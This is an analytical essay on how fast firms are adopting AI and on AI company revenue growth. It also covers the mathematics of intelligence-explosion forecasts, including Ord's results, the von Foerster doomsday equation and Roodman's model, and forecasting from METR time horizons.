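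| What the Census Bureau asked | First figure | Last figure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm use AI in producing goods or services? | 4.6% (start of 2024) | 10% (September 2025) |
| Does it use AI in any business function? | 17.3% (3–16 November 2025) | 24.6% (21 September–4 October 2026) |

Most of the apparent leap in the autumn of 2025 must come from the new wording. Growth since then has been steady. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. By October the actual share was slightly above that range. Half of American firms will use AI by the autumn of 2029 if the share keeps rising in a straight line, or around the end of 2028 if it follows an S-shaped curve.

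Counting firms understates how many people work where AI is in use, because most firms are very small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering the first months of the new question, finds that 18% of firms used AI, but 32% when larger employers are given more weight. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that the share among firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7% by the 22 October release.

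On the other hand, a firm counts as a user even if it does very little with AI. The electrification figures measured a share of all mechanical power, and the equivalent for AI would be a share of all work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* dates to between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey found that 69% of their firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for only about an hour and a half a week on average, or 4% of a 40-hour week.

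According to People Matters, over 90% of these executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. The first version of the paper, with slightly different wording, put the share reporting no effect at over 80%. Average productivity could still have risen. If one firm in ten became 10% more productive and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 1%. A 1% gain at every firm could also go unreported, because few executives could detect it.

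The same executives expected larger but still modest effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, or just under half a percentage point a year, which is close to Cowen's guess for the whole economy. They expected employment to fall by 0.7%, while employees expected it to rise by 0.5%. All of them answered before the public could use Fable 5, so they may have had weaker models in mind.

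Later surveys find wider use but still not much reorganisation. In the 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 44% of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier, and 37% reported a positive effect on operating profit. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), which relays these results, adds that the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% among organisations with over $1 billion in revenue but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. In one sign of deeper change, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy a piece of software because they could build it themselves with AI.

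In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI. Of those users, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% had not changed the size of their workforce because of it. People who join a business programme are probably keener than most owners to try new tools, so the low rate of integration is more informative than the high rate of use.

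### Revenue that grows tenfold a year

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of firms that use it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that his company's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. It added another few billion in January 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that predictions of revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI have consistently been too low.

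Anthropic's revenue grew nearly a hundredfold from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. The share of American firms using AI, as measured by the old Census question, only about doubled between the start of 2024 and September 2025. Anthropic also sells abroad and to individuals, and it may have taken customers from rivals, but those can't account for a difference this large. Much of the growth must come from customers who already used AI and started spending far more on it, which a survey that counts users doesn't measure.

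Even so, $10 billion is tiny next to the world's wages, which the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, puts at over $50 trillion a year, about 5,000 times as much. Revenue growing tenfold every year would still take almost four years to reach that level. Amodei expects growth to slow somewhat during 2026, though he thinks AI companies' revenue might still grow three- to tenfold a year when it reaches the hundreds of billions. Productivity figures can therefore stay flat during very fast adoption, as long as adoption started from almost nothing.

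### Would firms hire a machine at once?

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejects slow adoption as an excuse for AI, calling the deployment lag "cope for missing capabilities". He cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's observation that highly skilled immigrants find a place in the economy immediately. Firms hire people without waiting for decades of complementary innovation. If AI were as able as those immigrants, firms should find it even easier to take on.

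Patel argues that firms could take on a capable AI more easily than they hire people. A new employee needs months to learn how a firm works, but an AI could read all the firm's messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. Hiring a person is also risky, because the employer can't be sure of getting a good one, whereas a firm could use as many copies as it liked of an AI already known to do the work well. He concludes that AI can't do the work, because if it could, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it, and they aren't.

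The comparison with immigrants is imperfect because a new accountant steps into an existing job, with a manager who knows how to supervise accountants and laws that establish who is responsible for a false return. None of this exists yet for AI, though some immigrants face a similar problem, such as foreign doctors who have to requalify before they can practise. Immigrants also arrive a few at a time. One skilled newcomer can fit in within weeks, but a firm that doubled its staff overnight would be in chaos for months, however talented the newcomers were.

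Patel's argument from revenue has another problem. He writes that because AI companies don't earn trillions, his earlier definition of AGI must have been too narrow. He may be right, but anyone who always attributes low revenue to a lack of ability can never find evidence of slow adoption. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case in which adoption is easy.

Patel needs nobody's permission to use AI on his podcast transcripts, yet he still hires people to pick out clips, because models don't improve on the job as people do. Freelance work is also easy to hand to AI, since a client sends some files, gets others back, and doesn't have to reorganise anything. In October 2025 the best AI could complete hardly any freelance projects, so lack of ability explained nearly all of why AI wasn't doing this work. After the rapid gains of 2026, slow adoption may explain more of it.

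Amodei answered that adoption is "extremely fast, but not instant". His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which any developer can set up easily. Big financial and pharmaceutical companies are adopting it much faster than they usually adopt anything, he said, but still many months after individual enthusiasts and young start-ups. At a large company, the lawyers have to approve it and it has to pass security checks. Its leaders have to be convinced it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain it to the people two levels below them and plan how to get it to 3,000 developers.

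He described two exponential curves, one for what models can do and a second, following behind it, for their spread through the economy. On this picture a short lag can leave a wide gap. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, and firms are L months behind, then

length of task at a typical firm = length for the newest model × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose the newest AI model can handle 16-hour tasks, and this length doubles every four months. A firm one year behind is using AI that can handle two-hour tasks. Someone comparing the newest model with that firm's output would see an eightfold gap and might think adoption had stalled, even though the firm was only a year behind.

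The two men disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. When Patel said that some people claim AI is basically AGI and only diffusion is holding it back, Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He added that if the AI he expects, a "country of geniuses in a data center", already existed, everyone in the room would know it. So both reject the strong form of premise 1. Patel accepts that adoption would cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei puts it at months for a product like Claude Code. Neither expects the decades-long delay that Narayanan and Kapoor do.

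### A test inside the AI companies

AI companies are a good test of how much adoption lag explains, because they have so little of it. Their staff build the models and use them before anyone else. Nobody has to sell them the product, and faster research gives them a direct advantage over rivals. If lag were the main reason AI has not transformed the world, AI should already have transformed these companies.

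Anthropic handed research tasks over to Claude within a few months, which shows how quickly a willing organisation can move. But people still direct that research, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop between AI and AI research was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Slow internal approval isn't holding Anthropic back from using Claude, so the main obstacle there must be ability, computing power for experiments, or some other weak link.

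The test isn't perfect, because even an AI company might keep people in jobs that AI could do. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable once AI can match human researchers at equal cost, but add that slow adoption or regulation could still keep people employed. Competition between AI companies should make long delays of this kind rare.

Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced developers used AI on code they knew well. They felt more productive, but by Patel's account their output was about 20% lower. These developers had already adopted AI, so slow adoption can't explain why it didn't help them.

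Adoption lag still matters in some settings. AI companies differ from hospitals in more than their speed of adoption, because they mostly write code and run experiments on computers, which is what AI does best. Programmers at other companies make a fairer comparison. A developer at a bank does much the same work as one at a start-up and can use the same agent, but gets it many months later. That delay is purely a deployment lag, even though the product is unusually easy to install. If each use of a product needs its own safety tests or a change in the law, the lag could easily exceed the two years that premise 3 allows.

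Premise 3 is therefore roughly true inside AI companies but false for much of the economy. Slow adoption helps explain why output and employment look so ordinary, but it explains little about why no intelligence explosion has happened.

### When people choose to wait

Deliberate restraint can look like slow adoption from outside, but it could end as soon as the people responsible changed their minds. A company can pause training, withhold a finished model, or let only selected customers use it. Governments, investors and local residents can also stop a data centre. The length of the delay varies greatly between these cases.

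Withholding models has caused delays of up to a few months. When METR reported on the speed-up at Anthropic in November 2026, the models behind it had finished training between days and about four months earlier, and the public had been waiting for them since. Part of the wait may have been ordinary testing. A model that customers can't use does nothing for productivity at a bank or a hospital, but its maker can still use it for research. Withholding a model, or limiting access to it, therefore delays AI's economic effects without slowing the loop in which AI improves AI.

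A training pause slows the loop because it delays every later model. The delay is usually little more than the length of the pause, and less if rivals carry on. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a one-month pause makes it 16% shorter on any later date than it would have been without the pause, and a three-month pause makes it 41% shorter. In a year when it would have grown eightfold, it would still grow almost fivefold with a three-month pause.

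For data centres, the delay depends on how fast the supply of chips is growing. The world's stock of AI chips has roughly tripled each year. If a share x of the expected stock is missing because of cancelled projects, and growth otherwise continues as before, the stock reaches its planned size late by

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln 3

| Share of expected chips missing | Delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 weeks |
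| 10% | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 3 months |
| 50% | 8 months |

Cancelling one data center would probably delay AI progress by days or weeks, particularly if the chips went somewhere else. Opposition that slowed construction everywhere would cause a much longer delay. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year instead of tripling, a ninefold increase would take more than three years instead of two.

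Delays of this length in 2026 can't explain the puzzle, because Solow's paradox had already returned by then. The executives who reported no effect were describing the three years to January, when they were using models that anyone could buy. At most, restraint explains why the public hasn't yet seen the newest models' effect on the economy, which would have taken more than a few months to appear anyway.

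Restraint could matter much more in the future. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even if AI became able to accelerate its own progress. Some limits, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature, have no end date, unlike a pause. The faster progress becomes, the more of it a short pause would delay. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, a three-month pause would delay as much progress as two and a half years of research produces today.

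## Why small errors move the predicted date by decades

A small error in estimating how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement can shift the predicted date of a singularity by decades, or change the prediction to "never", because each improvement affects how fast the next one comes. By comparison, a training pause or a slow approval process delays AI's effects by months or years. Predictions would be this sensitive to small errors even if everyone agreed about what AI can do today.

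### The growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion come down to one equation. Let A be AI's capability, on a scale that starts at 1. Then

growth of A per year = k × Aʳ

Here k sets the starting pace, and r is the elasticity that would reveal a mathematical singularity: when A rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by r%. (The letter stood for the return to research in the model of the AI loop, which is a related but different quantity.) Growth is exponential when r is 1, and when r is above 1, A passes every finite level by a definite date. To find the date, add up the time that each small gain takes, from A = 1 all the way to infinity. The total is

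years until A is infinite = 1 / (k × (r − 1))

In the table below, k is 1 a year, so every path starts at a pace that would double A in about eight months.

| r | A after one year | Years until A is a million | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 2.79 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 14 | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 30 | Never |
| 0.8 | 2.49 | 74 | Never |

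An error in r matters most when r is close to 1. Lowering r from 1.5 to 1.45 delays the infinite date by less than three months, while lowering it from 1.1 to 1.05 delays it by ten years. These paths are also hard to tell apart at the start. After a year, the path that becomes infinite in ten years is less than 6% ahead of the path that never does. No existing measure of AI capability is that precise. For example, the upper end of METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten times the lower end.

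Hardly anyone expects A to become infinite, so the column for a millionfold gain is more realistic. None of its entries is "never", but they still vary widely. If someone measures r as 1, give or take 0.1, the millionfold gain could be anywhere from 7.5 to 30 years away.

### How well anyone can measure the exponent

Real estimates are much less certain than that. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published figures for the return to software research, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use a model in which r is almost equal to this return once AI does all the research. They assume a starting pace of one doubling every four and a half months. With the same assumptions, the published figures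 give these waits, counted from the day AI takes over all the research:

| Where the estimate comes from | Return to research | Range | Time until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7.7 years |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.7 years |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.1 years |
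| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 7 months |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so each of those four studies is compatible with either an explosion or no explosion. An explosion would take about four and a half years at the top of the chess range and less than six months at the top of the other three.

Tadepalli also ran a simulation 200,000 times, drawing its inputs from the published ranges. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over more research tasks and become cheaper to run, both fast enough. This happened in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The result depended mainly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Published estimates of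 this rate differ about tenfold.

More data of the same kind might not help much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates track how efficiently developers train AI, but the efficiency of running it also matters. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. Economists have checked their growth models only against growth of a few per cent a year, far less than an explosion would produce.

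Li and colleagues illustrate how this uncertainty affects the date by taking a published 90% interval for the return, from 0.727 to 2.094, and spreading the probability smoothly across it. This gives a 74% chance that the return is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because returns just above 1, though unlikely, lead to enormous waits. Doubling the length of a long wait only halves the chance of exceeding it, so longer and longer waits keep raising the average without limit. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

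Even if we knew r exactly, the date would still be uncertain, because discoveries arrive partly by luck. In one version of the model, each new idea doubles capability and the return is 1.386. The expected time left is then 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. These multiples stay the same however close the explosion is, so the range is about two to seven years when capability doubles about once a year, and about two to seven months when it doubles about once a month.

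### A calm present and a near date

On a path that leads to infinity, the growth rate depends only on r and the time left:

yearly growth rate = 1 / ((r − 1) × years left)

The growth rate doubles each time the remaining time halves. If r = 2, which is close to the value in the best-known historical example, A grows at 2.5% a year forty years before the date and 5% a year twenty years before. Over those two decades A doubles, but the growth rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points, which people might easily attribute to good policy. Growth reaches 10% ten years before the date, 20% five years before and 100% one year before. More than half of the forty years can therefore pass before growth looks extraordinary.

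A growth rate of 2% doesn't determine the date by itself, because it puts infinity 50 years away if r is 2, 25 years away if r is 3 and 500 years away if r is 1.1. The formula also shows how a predicted date can keep moving later. Suppose a forecaster assumes r = 2, measures growth of 5% a year and predicts a singularity in 20 years. If growth is still 5% the next year, the same calculation again gives 20 years.

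Li and colleagues find that detecting acceleration takes a while, though it might be easier than predicting the date. They imagine an observer who knows the starting pace and has to decide whether growth is steady or accelerating at one specified rate. If each idea doubles capability and the return is again 1.386, their formula implies that this observer needs eight or nine doublings to keep the risk of error to 5%. By then, only about a tenth of the expected time before the singularity is left. Observers could detect acceleration earlier if ideas were smaller and more frequent, but real observers don't know the starting pace or the rate of acceleration to look for.

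### Ord's results

The equation with Aʳ is only one way to describe a feedback loop, and economists often choose it for convenience. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord works out what happens under more general assumptions.

His first result is that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. One example is A growing at a rate of A × ln A per year instead of k × Aʳ. If A starts at 2, it is about 7 after one year, 170 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four, but it is finite on every date. If the logarithm is squared, so that the rate is A × (ln A)², A reaches infinity at a definite time.

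The first of these two paths shows why an elasticity above 1 doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. On that path the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which is always above 1 but gradually falls towards it. When A is about 22,000, the elasticity is 1.1, and a researcher who measured it then might wrongly conclude that a singularity was coming.

Ord's second result concerns the time that improvement takes. The equation treats feedback as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. He proves that capability becomes infinite by a finite date only if two conditions hold:

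- The generation times shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- Capability grows without limit over those rounds.

Even if the rounds shrink towards zero, their total length can be infinite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the first thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, the first million take about 14, and the total keeps growing without limit. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, all the rounds together take two years. Here too, a small difference in how quickly the rounds shrink has a large effect. If the nth round takes 1/nᵖ years, the total is infinite when p is 1, about a century when p is 1.01, under 11 years when p is 1.1, and 2.6 years when p is 1.5.

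Bigger improvements in each round can't make up for rounds that stay too long. Even if every new system were a billion times better than the last, a company that needed at least a month per round would complete at most twelve rounds a year, and capability would still be finite. If the rounds shrink fast enough, capability can become infinite by a finite date even if each round adds only the same small amount. Li and colleagues reach a compatible result in a separate model, where any fixed delay in the feedback rules out a date at which capability becomes infinite.

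Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of AI self-improvement can become instantaneous. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but designing a better training method takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He describes a plausible path on which progress accelerates as people hand the work to AI and the rounds get shorter, then settles into much faster exponential growth, and finally levels off. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

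Progress could still be fast, and possibly dangerous, without a singularity in the mathematical sense. For example, if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Ord's third result is that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude a singularity, because whether capability becomes infinite depends on its entire future course. For example, capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that looks like it is approaching a singularity, but it never becomes infinite if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Ruling out a singularity because the feedback loop is weak today could also be a mistake, since the loop may become strong later. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some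 evidence against. He also suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to define than intelligence.

His last result concerns what A measures. METR's time horizon resembles what engineers call the mean time between failures. If an AI has a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour of a task, its 50% horizon is 16 hours. At 1% an hour the horizon is about 69 hours, at 0.1% it is about 29 days of continuous work, and at zero it is infinite. Over that whole range, the AI's success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 95.8% to 100%. An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks METR uses, but it could still be unable to learn on the job or choose a good research question. Extending a curve of time horizons until it becomes vertical therefore gives the date when one test stops being useful, which need not be the date of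 an intelligence explosion.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known attempt to calculate such a date from data concerned people, not machines. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three researchers at the University of Illinois, published an equation for world population in the journal Science. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. The three argued that people can communicate and so work together against nature, which means that a larger population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of the population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

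population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the growth equation, r was about 2.01. The curve matched two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of 7%. At 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, the equation divides by zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster didn't believe this would happen and used the date to get people's attention.

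The equation matched world population fairly well for decades. Stuart Umpleby lists two later articles in Science titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that there were still more people than the equation predicted in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. The population fell below the curve around 2000. The equation predicted about 200 billion people at the start of 2026, and there were a little over eight billion on 13 November.

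The equation failed because birth rates fell. For most of history, people who found better ways to grow food ended up with more children and not much more to eat. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) explains that in the past century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards rose. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The equation required it to keep rising, reaching 2.1% by about 1980 and 3% by 1994.

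The mechanism behind the equation had stopped working about 25 years before 1994, while the population was still ahead of schedule. Population had grown faster than the equation required in the 1960s, and the lead took decades to disappear. Anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the prediction was holding, even though the growth rate had already shown that it wasn't. A failing AI forecast would probably also show up in the pace of progress before it showed up in the level of capability.

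Von Foerster and his colleagues gave a margin of error of 5.5 years. It covered the scatter of the data around their curve, but not the possibility that the curve had the wrong shape. Even with the same kind of curve, the date was much less certain than that. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can change the equation's settings, reports a reasonably good fit with doomsday around 2100. That fit raises the exponent in the equation from 0.99 to 1.17 and so lowers r from 2.01 to about 1.85, a modest change that moves doomsday by more than seventy years.

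### An explosion in 2047

Sixty years later, David Roodman repeated the exercise with economic output, which he considers a better guide than population to people's ability to innovate. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are mostly guesses about population multiplied by a subsistence income. Output grew faster as the economy got larger, so the simple curve that fits best again leads to infinity.

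Roodman's main improvement was to include chance. In his model, random shocks such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions push output up or down, and each shock affects everything that follows. He ran the model forward 10,000 times from 2019. On the median path, output became infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The chance that output would never become infinite was practically zero. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043, compared with 3% or less in standard projections.

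Chance strongly affects when growth explodes in such a model. In Roodman's simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, half of the histories had exploded by 1527. Of the twenty he plotted, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. A history that reaches 2026 without exploding is therefore not unusual in this model.

Roodman's model also makes errors that chance doesn't explain well. He fitted it to the data up to each point in history and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high. The four latest data points, all since 1990, were low. If the model were right, high and low errors would be scattered at random instead of coming in runs. Recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies.

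To stay on Roodman's best-fit curve, the world economy would have to grow from $74 trillion in 2019 to about $500 trillion in 2037, or about 11% a year. Every year of ordinary growth raises the rate needed in the remaining years. If growth had averaged 3% until 2026, it would have to average about 17% from then until 2037.

Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output either. New ideas take time to spread, and this delay rules out infinite output, much as in Ord's theorem. When he added natural resources to a related model, the booming economy used them up and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run tendency is towards instability, with AI as the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. That claim is weaker than a predicted date but better supported. The range of 16 years, like von Foerster's 5.5, leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure, and von Foerster's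 equation failed because its structure was wrong.

### What "not yet" proves

If dates are this uncertain, the fact that no takeoff has happened should change people's minds only moderately. Suppose someone thinks the loop is equally likely to be strong, with a 50% chance of takeoff by now, or weak, with a 5% chance. Seeing no takeoff should then lower their probability of a strong loop from 50% to about 34%. The starting numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

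Without a takeoff, the strong loop keeps half of its probability and the weak one keeps 95%:

chance of a strong loop = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

One period without takeoff therefore lowers the probability of the strong loop from 50% to 34%, which is a real drop but far from a refutation. If a second period of the same length passes with the same chances and no takeoff, the probability falls to about 22%, and after a third to about 13%. The chance of takeoff in the coming period changes even less, from 27.5% at the outset to about 20% after one quiet period.

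How much the lack of a takeoff counts against a strong feedback loop depends on how likely such a loop was to cause one by now. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the loop is strong, and was 90% sure that a strong loop would have caused a takeoff by now, should lower that 50% to under 10%. But if a strong loop can't cause a takeoff until AI does nearly all of the research, then neither a strong loop nor a weak one would have caused a takeoff by late 2026, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

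People can therefore draw different conclusions from the same uneventful year. Anyone who expected an explosion as soon as AI could write good code was wrong and should say so. But the prediction that an explosion will come only after AI can run a whole research programme by itself has not yet been tested. That prediction is reasonable as long as the person making it says in advance what AI must be able to do and how soon the explosion should follow, because otherwise no number of quiet years could count against it.

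Other evidence can also outweigh the quiet. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. A weak loop can also produce a doubling, so the finding doesn't prove that the loop is strong. But if a doubling were twice as likely with a strong loop as with a weak one, again only as an illustration, the finding would raise the probability of a strong loop from 34% back to about 51%.

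## How forecasts are made and how they have fared

Published dates for human-level AI or a singularity usually come from extending a trend, modeling the inputs that produce AI, or surveying many people and taking the median answer. Feedback makes any such date sensitive to small errors. But forecasts often differ by years even before feedback enters the calculation, because they use different data and predict different events.

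### Extending a trend

Most trend forecasts for AI use METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target horizon. The start could be 16 hours, since METR measured at least that for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The target could be 2,000 hours, about what one person works in a year. The horizon would then have to grow 125-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings.

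Estimates of the doubling time from METR's data range from about three to seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The faster rate was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026 METR repeated the analysis with more tasks and got doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The writer Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results, gives 129 days since 2023. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put it at 3.6 months.

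| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 17-fold | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 months | METR's November update | 10-fold | 2.1 years |
| 4 months | Anthropic | 8-fold | 2.3 years |
| 129 days | Poleg, since 2023 | 7-fold | 2.5 years |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 3.7 years |

Projections from the spring of 2026 suggest that AI could do a year's work in one task sometime between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. This two-year range comes entirely from the choice of which period of past models to use for the projection. A short period reflects how developers build AI now but contains few models, while a long one contains more models, many of them built by methods that developers have since abandoned.

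The forecaster also has to assume that the curve will keep its shape. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that runs to infinity. An S-curve, which eventually flattens, is harder to rule out because its early part looks just like steady doubling. METR doesn't fit one because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Anthropic says that its own trends may turn out to be S-curves, but that it has not seen any of them bend.

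Even a perfect fit to the time horizons does not measure ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI has no unit of improvement that, like a degree Celsius, always stands for the same amount. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two may take a larger or smaller improvement than doubling it from 1,000 hours to 2,000.

### The finishing line and the end of the ruler

METR's data do not show how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace an engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median, the date by which he gives it a 50% chance, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut his estimate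 of the horizon such a coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one.

That decision alone removes 1.6 doublings. At the project's doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months, it moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder six or seven months earlier, even though no AI system has improved.

The time horizon AI needs to reach might be much shorter still. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that hardly any task is a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long. Someone fixing a bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a team can split a year's project into pieces, write down how they fit together and work on them separately. If AI agents could do the same, a horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for projects of any size. Reaching 80 hours instead of 2,000 would take 4.6 fewer doublings, or a year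 and a half less at four months per doubling. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because a team does better when everyone understands the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

METR also has trouble measuring the latest models, because its method works only if a model fails often enough on the longest tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's estimate of the task length at which the model's success rate fell to 50% was therefore close to the length of the longest tasks, and the true figure could have been far higher.

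Longer tasks are slow and expensive to add. Timing three people on each of ten tasks that take a year would require thirty years of paid work, so METR relies more on estimates for the longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues extended the range in November, and Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the length of task that AI can finish starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours in the spring of 2028.

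All of this concerns METR's own tasks, and METR expects horizons for economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI has published figures for its own research. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that takes four to eight. Since the agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's research was about three hours at most, while METR's tasks suggested a week. If the horizon doubles every four months, a gap of that size delays every forecast date by more than a year.

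Whether the gap is widening matters more, because a slower pace lengthens the whole wait, while a lower starting point delays the date only once. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length they could handle at that success rate at least doubled in seven months. Naam finds that the length of task they complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. Both can be true if agents succeed at some harder tasks but still fail too often at easier ones.

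### What biological anchors got wrong

Cotra also made the best-known forecast based on inputs. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, she estimated the computing power needed to train an AI that could transform the economy. She based this on biological comparisons, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime of learning, or all the computation in the evolution of animals. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Her median estimate was about 2050.

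The weakest input was the progress of algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for training every two to three years, but a later estimate is that efficiency triples every year. Over six years, halving the requirement every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of about 5, while tripling efficiency every year reduces it by a factor of about 730, nearly 140 times as much as the forecast assumed.

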